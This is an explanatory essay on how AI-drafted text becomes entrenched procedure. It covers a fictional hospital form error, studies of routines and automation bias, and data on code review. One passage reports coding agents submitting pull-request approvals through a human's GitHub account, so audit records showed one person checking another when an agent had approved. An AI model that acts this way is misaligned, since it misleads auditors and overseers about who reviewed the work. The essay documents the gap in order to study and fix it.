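# How AI output becomes institutional procedure through copying and approval

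## From a model's answer to a standing procedure

Organisations use language models, AI systems that generate text, to draft letters, forms, policies and computer code. Many of these drafts are used only once, but others end up in documents that the organisation keeps. For example, an employee pastes a model's paragraph into a form, a manager approves the form, other departments copy it, and staff eventually follow the wording as normal procedure. By then, nobody may remember that a model wrote it. If the paragraph contained an error, staff now follow that error as a rule. The form may also be used as input or training data for later models.

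Here, a *template* is a document, form or piece of code that people keep so that others can copy and adapt it. A *procedure* is a way of doing something that members of an organisation follow without deciding afresh each time. A template can go unread for years, and many procedures have never been written down.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. For an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probabilities multiply:

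P(answer) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here c is the *context*, the text the model receives when it answers, including the user's question, any standing instructions and any documents that software has fetched for it. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers fixed in *training*. An algorithm first adjusts the parameters to give higher probability to the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Further rounds of training then favour answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks.

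The formula does not test whether a statement is true. Developers can attach a search engine or a database, but the results only add more context. A wrong number therefore appears in the same fluent prose as a right one.

A document in a model's context affects only the answers for which the model receives it, and removing it ends its influence. A document in the training data, along with millions of other documents, slightly shifts the model's parameters, and its effect remains until developers train the model again. That effect may be undetectable when the document is one page among billions, while the same page in the context can determine the answer.

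### Five steps, and an invented example

The path from answer to procedure has five steps: output, acceptance, approval, copying, and return to a model. The hospital and its medical rule in the following example are fictional.

The hospital's guideline calls for a blood test two weeks after a patient starts a certain blood-pressure drug, because the drug can damage the kidneys. A doctor asks a language model to draft a discharge template, the form staff use to write instructions for patients going home. The model's output is clear and well organised, but it includes the line "Blood test in six weeks".

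Acceptance is the doctor's decision to use the model's answer. She checks the drug names and rewrites two sentences, but does not check the interval, which looks reasonable. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, could explain such a miss, as could haste.

An *approval* is a recorded act by which an authorised person or account accepts something for use. The hospital's forms committee approves the template and gives it a version number and a date. Anyone who opens the form later can see that the committee accepted it, but not whether any member checked the six-week figure against the guideline.

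Two other wards then adapt the form. The appointments office sets its booking software to offer slots six weeks out, and someone writes a patient leaflet to match. Correcting the original form would now fix only one of five places. This is *entrenchment*, in which an error or habit persists because other documents, code or decisions depend on it or repeat it.

The interval can return to a model through its context or through training. The return through context is quick. If the hospital gives staff an assistant that searches internal documents and a nurse asks when the blood test is due, the software fetches the approved template and the model answers "six weeks", now based on an official document. The return through training happens when the hospital posts the leaflet on its website, a developer's software collects the page, and a later model trains on it. A single leaflet would have little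 effect on that model. The concern is about large volumes of model output, and it includes model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on such output.

The process can stop at any step. The doctor might look up the guideline, a pharmacist on the committee might object, or a ward nurse might know that the correct interval is two weeks. The same five steps can also spread a correct answer. If the draft had given the right interval, copying would have brought it to wards whose old forms left out the blood test. Copying also preserves quirks, which are a model's recurring habits, such as a phrase it uses often, and these may do no harm.

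### What turns a document into a procedure

Whether an approved form becomes a hospital procedure depends on what staff do next, which researchers on organisations have studied as routines. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues trace the idea to economists and management scholars of the mid-twentieth century, who saw a routine as a fixed response that an organisation has learned over time. Such a response reduces search and simplifies choice. A discharge template has the same appeal, since the doctor who fills it in does not have to look up the interval.

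In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) challenged the view that routines only produce inertia. They distinguished two aspects that every routine needs. The *ostensive* aspect is the abstract idea of the routine, and the *performative* aspect is the specific actions that specific people take at specific times and places. A written procedure is neither, though Feldman and colleagues describe a long-standing confusion in the field between routines and the documents that describe them.

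In the hospital, the template is the written document. The ostensive aspect is the staff's shared understanding that "these patients get a blood test at six weeks", and the performative aspect is a nurse booking one of those tests on a Monday morning. The error has become procedure once staff share that understanding and act on it.

People who carry out a routine also alter it. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, described how participants changed routines in response to earlier results. They could repair a routine after a bad outcome, expand it when the outcome opened up new possibilities, or strive for something better when the outcome fell short of their ideals. A nurse who sees two patients come back with kidney trouble in the fourth week may start crossing out "six" and writing "two", which makes the practice right while the printed form is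 still wrong. Or the committee may correct the form while the ward continues the old practice from habit. The number of documents that contain an error is therefore not the number of patients who receive the wrong care.

Records can hide this gap. Feldman and colleagues cite Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of filing in triplicate, a task with seven defined steps that became complicated as soon as people had to do it. Staff used their practical sense to make it look, in the end, as if they had followed the sequence. How easily people can make such adjustments depends on their tools. A paper form is easy to overwrite by hand, but booking software that offers only six-week slots makes the nurse's repair much harder.

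The approved template fits the sociologist Lynne Zucker's definition of an institutional pattern of action well. Zucker (1987) describes such a pattern as rule-like, external to the individual, and part of formal structures that do not depend on particular people. The form will stay even if the doctor who accepted the draft leaves the hospital.

Many binding norms have no better foundation than a wrong number. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives the examples of handshakes and black clothes at funerals. These practices could have been different, but once they are in place, people treat departures as errors, and changing them becomes a difficult collective action problem. Some of these norms turn out to be useful whatever their origin. A follow-up interval is not arbitrary in the way a handshake is, because there is a fact about when kidney damage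 shows up in the blood. But two weeks and six weeks look equally sensible to the clerk who books the test, so for the clerk the interval works much like a convention.

### How long an arbitrary judgement survives

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long a group would maintain an arbitrary judgement. They used a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. People are unsure how far the light moves because they have nothing to judge the distance against, and Muzafer Sherif had already shown that they shift their estimates towards those of others.

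*How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) describes one version in which each group had three members, two of them confederates who had agreed to report very large movements. The one genuine participant came to report large movements too. The experimenters then replaced one person per "generation" with a new participant, starting with the two confederates, until nobody from the original group was left.

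*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that significant traces of the exaggeration remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate had gone. After that, estimates tended to return to the level of groups that had never contained a confederate. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can pass a baseless judgement on to newcomers, and that it can die out without anyone campaigning against it.

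The exaggeration would fade if each generation passed on only a fixed share k of what it inherited, because newcomers partly trust the group and partly trust their own eyes. After n generations, kⁿ of the exaggeration would remain. With k = 0.5, about 3 per cent is left after five generations; with k = 0.9, about 59 per cent. These values are illustrations, not estimates from the data. How long the error lasts depends heavily on how much weight newcomers give to what the group already does.

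Zucker's 1977 experiment used the same illusion and the same replacement of members. One condition repeated the original study. In others, she asked participants to think of the situation as something like an organisation or an office, where people have different tasks and the office stays the same when one person retires and another arrives. Kashima reports that this framing strengthened transmission compared with the repeat of the original, and Mesoudi and Whiten report that participants passed on the arbitrary norm with significantly greater fidelity. The light and the dark room were the same in each condition, so the change in instructions was enough to produce the difference.

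It is less clear which part of the instructions produced the result. Kashima stresses the continuity of the office, while Mesoudi and Whiten take the result as a sign that people conform more when they think of themselves as group members. The instructions included both ideas, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

I would not carry either result straight over to a hospital template, and the differences cut both ways.

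Everyone who joined Jacobs and Campbell's groups looked at the light themselves, and their own perception pulled the estimate back towards normal. A person who copies a discharge form usually doesn't see the kidney results that could prompt a correction. Pasted text doesn't drift either, because software reproduces "six weeks" exactly. So k equals 1 until somebody replaces the line, which removes the error from that copy at once. However, participants in the dark room had little reason to object to an estimate, while a hospital has pharmacists, written guidelines and patients who come back ill, all of which can expose an error.

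### Instructions without reasons

A habit seems to last better when people explain it to their successors than when the successors have to infer it from past behaviour. The evidence is an economic experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, reviewed by Mesoudi and Whiten. Successive pairs of players earned something only if both chose the same one of two options, but one player would earn more from the first option and the other from the second. When the previous pair advised players which option to choose and why, long-lasting conventions formed, with brief bursts of change between them. When players saw only the record of earlier choices and earnings, their behaviour kept fluctuating.

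The advice in that experiment came with reasons, which a template usually leaves out. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, studied what happens to the reasons as people pass an instruction on. Participants read about an island where purple berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks, then wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next participants learned about the island only from one of those summaries, and the process continued for four generations of about 90 people per scenario. Over time, more and more summaries contained only "Don't eat the purple berries". Across five such scenarios, average agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.48 to 4.32 on a six-point scale, although the original text described a danger and stated no rule.

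Two variations more closely resemble the problem with copied forms. In one, the original text called the berries only "icky" and mentioned no danger, yet agreement that they were unsafe rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth. In the other, the berries were unsafe for a different group, the Hibbles, but by the fourth generation 44 per cent of summaries gave Glerks a bare instruction, up from 9 per cent. In the same way, staff could apply a follow-up interval written for one drug to patients on another once the line explaining its purpose is gone.

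All the participants were adults in the United States, and each learner knew about the island only from one summary. Partington and colleagues note that a rule might not form if peers disagree, messages are inconsistent or the speaker has little authority. Hospital staff encounter all three conditions.

### When copying improves practice

Other experiments replaced group members in the same way but gave them a task that could be done well or badly. Mesoudi and Whiten describe groups that built paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers. Later generations' planes flew further and their towers stood taller. Mesoudi and Whiten add that these studies did not compare the groups with one person practising alone for the same length of time, so the gains do not prove that the groups achieved something no individual could.

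In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues measured how much the results of a choice shape the tradition that forms around it. Groups of four students chose together between word puzzles on red cards, which paid each member 10 cents, and puzzles on blue cards, which paid 25 cents but brought a forced pause. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced one member, for 10 to 15 generations. With a three-minute pause, red earned more over time, and all six groups strongly preferred it by the fourth generation. With a two-minute pause, red still earned more on average, but the groups varied more, and two of them later swung heavily towards blue. With a one-minute pause, blue earned more, but the groups preferred it only weakly and their choices fluctuated a lot.

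The groups could talk, and they saw their earnings after every puzzle. A hospital gets much weaker feedback when an interval is wrong. Most patients might come to no harm from a late test, and those who do may turn up weeks later on another ward, where nobody connects the harm with a line on the discharge form.

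## Why people accept wrong output

The doctor in the invented hospital was the first person who could have caught the wrong interval, but she missed it. Researchers first described this kind of mistake in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision-support software. The tendency behind it, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error.

A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as the doctor did. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The doctor would have made an omission error if the draft had left out a warning about a dangerous drug combination and she had not noticed.

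Commission errors are easier to study because an experimenter can give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. But someone who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, the *negative consultation*, in which a person first judges a case correctly, then switches to the wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

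### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and most statements in a good draft are right. In a simple model, a reviewer checks a statement only if

p × L > c

where p is the probability, as the reviewer sees it, that the statement is wrong, L is the loss to the reviewer if an error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the doctor believes that 2 per cent of the model's statements are wrong, and that looking one up takes three minutes. Looking it up pays only if an error would cost her more than 150 minutes.

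Accepting some output without checking it is reasonable on this model. However, L covers only the doctor's own loss. She may think about the patients who will receive her form, but she has no reason to think about the other wards, the booking software and the leaflet that will later repeat the line.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when objecting to an AI's suggestion takes more work. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They presented each figure as an AI's suggestion, but had prepared the figures by hand and planted the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, so accepting every figure would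 have scored 43 per cent.

The extra work of typing a correction made participants less likely to object to a figure, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that controlled for age, attitudes and time spent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites only the missed errors from this experiment, which makes the extra work look more harmful than it was.

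The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. The six-week interval is this last type of error, since it looks wrong only to someone who knows the guideline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify.

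Reviewers also differ widely. In the experiment in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled clinical text and could accept a suggested label with a single click. Most accepted 10 to 20 per cent of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8 per cent and another 58 per cent. Even the typical rates add up over a long document. If a draft contains five errors and a reviewer has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If the chance of missing each error is 20 per cent, the figure rises to 67 per cent.

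Part of the difference may come from attitudes. About a week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

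### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information a person receives. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later while seeing predictions from a working AI system.

If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

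F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

where w is the weight of the advice. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that they adopted it completely. A closely related statistical model gave the experts' own estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions a weight of 0.44. With w = 0.44, an expert who would have said 20 per cent alone and then sees a prediction of 60 per cent ends up near 38 per cent. That can change what happens to the sample, because one form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells.

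Giving the AI's estimate a weight of about one half is not necessarily a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible. People who receive advice usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards it. The experts' estimates also improved with the AI, and without a time limit their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The weight becomes a bias when people don't lower it enough for bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts gave less weight to poor predictions but could not ignore them.

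These experts had at least formed their own view of each image two weeks earlier, but the hospital doctor sees "six weeks" before she has thought of any interval. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own hypothesis.

### Fluent wording, haste and weak accountability

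NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the plausible sound of a language model's errors the "fluency trap". Good prose plausibly lowers a reader's guard, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. People also accept wrong output when it isn't written in fluent prose. Rosbach's experts saw a percentage and some marked-up images, Beck's participants saw a number in a stock sentence, and both groups followed some of the wrong advice.

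To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach's study had experts judge half the images under a ten-second countdown. They made 19 negative consultations in 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all images, the weight experts gave the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to settle the question, and some earlier experiments found that people rely less on automation when hurried. A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a full waiting room.

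There is even less evidence on accountability. Bengio and colleagues write that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but accuracy did not improve. The bonus was small, most participants could not expect to win it, and it is quite different from having to explain a mistake to a patient.

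### Doctors and planted errors

Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

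| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but included none made without a suggestion, so the fall in accuracy reflects both losing a useful hint and being misled by a bad one. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the suggestions were also simulated, so the size of the fall may differ with a real product.

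*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

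Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors had no effect on the three cases where the recommendations were correct, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points. The errors lowered scores despite the physicians' training, but since all of them had received it, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

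This trial also had no group that worked without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure unaided performance. Wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Some evidence from patient care, too, long predates chatbots. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity often print a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

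Breast screening provides evidence on omission errors. Computer-aided detection software places prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram, and a reader may pay less attention to areas without them. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise experiments in which wrong prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified without the software. In one analysis, the software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Skill did not protect these readers as it had partly protected Dratsch's radiologists, perhaps because the best readers found the most cancers unaided and so could miss more by following the prompts.

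Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues also describe, clinicians received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. If people defer to advice regardless of its source, a wrong paragraph from a model can be just as persuasive when a colleague forwards it under her own name.

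A second model asked to check the output may also accept errors. Roy and colleagues asked AI agents to answer questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The most advanced of the four models abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding was attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The two versions also differed in format, so the comparison does not show that the attribution to a radiologist caused the difference.

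### How often experts resist

Most people in these experiments, apart from Dratsch's radiologists, rejected most of the wrong advice they saw. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of the 25 per cent threshold. The experts switched from their earlier answer to the AI's in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 per cent of all the assessments, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that a 2012 review found in other medical fields.

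The chance that an expert gives in to wrong advice may be higher than 7 per cent, because the 560 assessments include images on which the AI was right and images that the expert had already misjudged. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in 140 of them, the 38 switches would be 27 per cent of the cases in which a switch could do harm. However, the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. Experts who estimate the same image twice without help will sometimes land on different sides of the threshold, and the experiment had no unaided group to show how often this happens.

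Ziadeh and Knoche examined why studies of automation bias disagree. Of the studies they collected, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training on tasks outside their normal work. Three had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. (These add up to ten, not nine, so one of the counts is wrong.) In all four studies that found no bias, experts worked on tasks from their own field.

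Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly, meaning that L in the earlier model was close to zero. This explanation is reasonable, though the studies also differed in difficulty, the kind of data and the systems they tested. It is hard to apply to Dratsch's radiologists, because reading mammograms is their job and the effect was very large. However, no patient was waiting for the result, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

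It is uncertain whether such a run of good advice matters. Some of Beck's participants received three correct suggestions at the start and others received three wrong ones, yet the two groups performed about equally well on the remaining seven. Three suggestions may be too few to build or destroy trust. None of these experiments reproduces the experience of someone who has used a model every day for a year and seen thousands of answers.

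Having several reviewers may not solve the problem. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors were fairly random when people labelled data from scratch, but more systematic when they corrected a machine's labels. People who have all seen the same suggestion can agree and still be wrong. If every member of the hospital's forms committee reads the draft with "six weeks" already in it, their agreement is weaker evidence that the interval is correct than if each had looked it up alone.

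### Whether the error outlives the tool

People who work with a faulty model may learn its mistakes and repeat them after their organisation has switched it off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and judged whether each patient was ill by which colour was more common. Some also saw recommendations from a supposed AI. It classified 50 of the 60 images correctly and always got the other ten wrong, in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark and 60 per cent light.

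In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who worked with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. The AI group still judged nearly eight out of ten correctly, so they usually trusted their eyes over the recommendation. The second experiment, with 199 participants, added 25 images that everyone judged without help. People who had worked with the AI kept making its type of error after the recommendations stopped.

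A follow-up with the same task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that warnings reduced this inheritance. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time helped more than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the two statements mean the same. Even when warned, participants who had AI support made more errors than a group that worked without it.

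Participants in these experiments had only just learned about the disease, so the AI supplied much of what they knew about it. A doctor with 20 years of experience has far more knowledge to check a bad recommendation against. Still, Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had unintentionally picked up the model's criteria. With a good model, such learning could improve their decisions.

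People can also lose the skill needed to notice an error. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 per cent lower three months after their clinics introduced AI support. Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested.

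An inherited error can also grow. According to Beck and colleagues' summary of Glickman and Sharot (2024), interacting with biased algorithms can amplify people's existing biases, and can do so more than interacting with other people. In the formula for the dark-room experiments, amplification corresponds to a share k above 1. If k were 1.2, for example, a bias would be about two and a half times its original size after five rounds, although no real judgement can drift in one direction forever.

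A bias keeps growing in this way only if people's judgements feed back into the model and the model's output then shifts their judgements again. A fixed number such as the six-week interval has little room to grow, but a general tendency, such as rating borderline patients as urgent, could become a little stronger each time.

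## What an approval shows, and what it leaves out

When the forms committee in the invented hospital approved the discharge template, it used its authority to put the template into service. It also gave people other than the doctor a chance to read the draft, and it became accountable for the result. The record does not show how closely anyone read the draft.

Staff who open the form later usually assume that somebody checked it. That is sensible, since a committee would be of little use if every ward had to repeat its work. How far the assumption misleads them depends on how often approvers read what they approve. Suppose that a share e of drafts contain an error, that approvers properly read a share r of all drafts, and that reading exposes a share d of the errors. If they reject every draft in which they find an error and accept the rest, the share of approved drafts that still contain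 an error is

e(1 − rd) / (1 − erd)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 per cent of drafts contain an error and that approvers catch 80 per cent of the faulty drafts they read. About 2 per cent of approved drafts then contain an error if the approvers read every draft, about 6 per cent if they read half of them, and 10 per cent if they read none. A later reader sees the same signature and date in all three cases.

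### Approvals at a software startup

The best measurements come from software development, because the tools record each step. A developer proposes a change to a codebase as a *pull request*. Colleagues can comment on it, approve it or ask for changes, and someone then merges it (adds it to the codebase) or rejects it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists four purposes of this review besides finding defects: sharing knowledge, training newcomers, keeping the team aware of changes, and governance.

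An approval can also serve as evidence for outsiders. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives an example from Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead, which builds software for analysing borrowers' financial documents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls, which clients wanted because their documents are confidential. Under SOC 2, companies are expected to authorise, test and approve their changes, but a second person does not have to review them. Bashi AI chose to offer such a review as evidence, requiring someone other than the author to approve each change and an automated test to pass.

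All three members of the team, Manji and two engineers, used coding agents, which are AI models that read and edit a codebase and run commands with little step-by-step direction. Manji ran many agent sessions in parallel through his own account on GitHub, the website that hosts the code. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted an approval, which GitHub recorded as Manji's.

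Between 21 July and 16 October 2026 the team merged 786 pull requests, 657 of which Manji associates with agents. From 3 October, excluding a bot's updates to outside software components, there were 263 merges into the main version of the code. All had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's, both for the exact version merged. An engineer's account had approved the change in 192 cases. In the other 71, or 27 per cent, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted it. In 57 of those 71 cases the change also carried markers of an agent's work, so agents had helped write the code and submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person checking another's work.

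Manji found this by searching the saved transcripts of his agent sessions for approval commands and matching them to GitHub's records. The transcripts don't show who made each decision. Sometimes Manji decided and a session passed his decision on, and sometimes he left the decision to the session, but he kept no record of which. Some of the 71 approvals may therefore rest on a careful human decision, but nobody can now identify which ones.

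| Question about a change | What GitHub's record held | What it could not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who prepared it? | The account that opened the pull request | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Who approved it? | The account, the version and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided, and what anyone read |
| Did the required test pass first? | The version tested, the result, and the start and end times | What the test covered at that date |
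| Who merged it? | The account and the time | Whether a person, a script or an agent acted, and on whose instruction |

Some merges in the twelve weeks lacked the required evidence. The 71 matter more here because they satisfied the rule in full.

The approvals from the engineers' accounts are also hard to interpret. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that a wrong figure be fixed. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account before anyone had fixed the figure. Review did catch some problems. This engineer found a test that had passed the automated check but failed in three of five runs on a local machine. Both engineers said review was useful when they tested a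 change against something outside the code under review, such as real data.

The study covers only one team and 263 merges over two weeks. Manji studied his own account and had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he could not tell whether agents had also submitted the engineers' approvals. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. No auditor has yet examined the evidence, but Manji expects one to read the approvals on those changes as his own. He recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people.

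### Whether people review less

Larger studies can't show who made a decision either, but they can count the visible signs of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61 per cent had no recorded review. That figure alone doesn't show that agents' work was neglected, because it includes no comparison with human work. In projects for which the study had both kinds, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8 per cent of 5,574 human ones.

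The kind of participation differed much more. Of the reviewed pull requests, people reviewed 8 per cent of the agents' work without an AI reviewer, compared with 25 per cent of the human work. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those on human pull requests.

These figures depend on what counts as review. Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review, even if the approver had spent an hour on the code, but they counted a comment that said only "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review. They also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

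Human review of agents' work may have increased. Agarwal and colleagues followed public projects over time and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14 per cent by early 2026. For 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The hospital doctor is in the same position, since she commissioned the draft and was the first to check it.

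Agarwal and colleagues began collecting developers' opinions because they could not explain such trends from project records. They used a language model to label a random sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described. Some writers expect review to become the bottleneck, while others think AI reviewers can replace people. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an agent's effect on software depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises review. Their material is evidence of what developers believe, and they warn that language models may have written some of it.

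The number of comments on a change roughly measures how much attention it receives. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counts human comments in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. The table excludes 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Its last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

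| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged pull requests | 48,039 | 33,535 | 9,697 |
| Share with a human review | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, where a person reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

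By June 2026, review comments per line had fallen to 46 per cent of their early-2024 level where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, and to 36 per cent where they did. Much of the fall comes from larger pull requests. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, while each reviewer had far more lines to read. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which reviewers would normally skip, so attention to the code that matters may have fallen less than comments per line did.

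The two June columns are also less distinct than they look. Many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request, so the "no AI use detected" column must include some AI-written code. Still, comments became sparser in both groups, which fits better with reviewers being short of time than with reviewers being lenient towards work they knew came from AI.

How closely work is reviewed may also depend on who submits it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

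### Twice the output, no more reverts

One company's records do not show developers undoing more changes, which they should have to do if thinner review let many more errors through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

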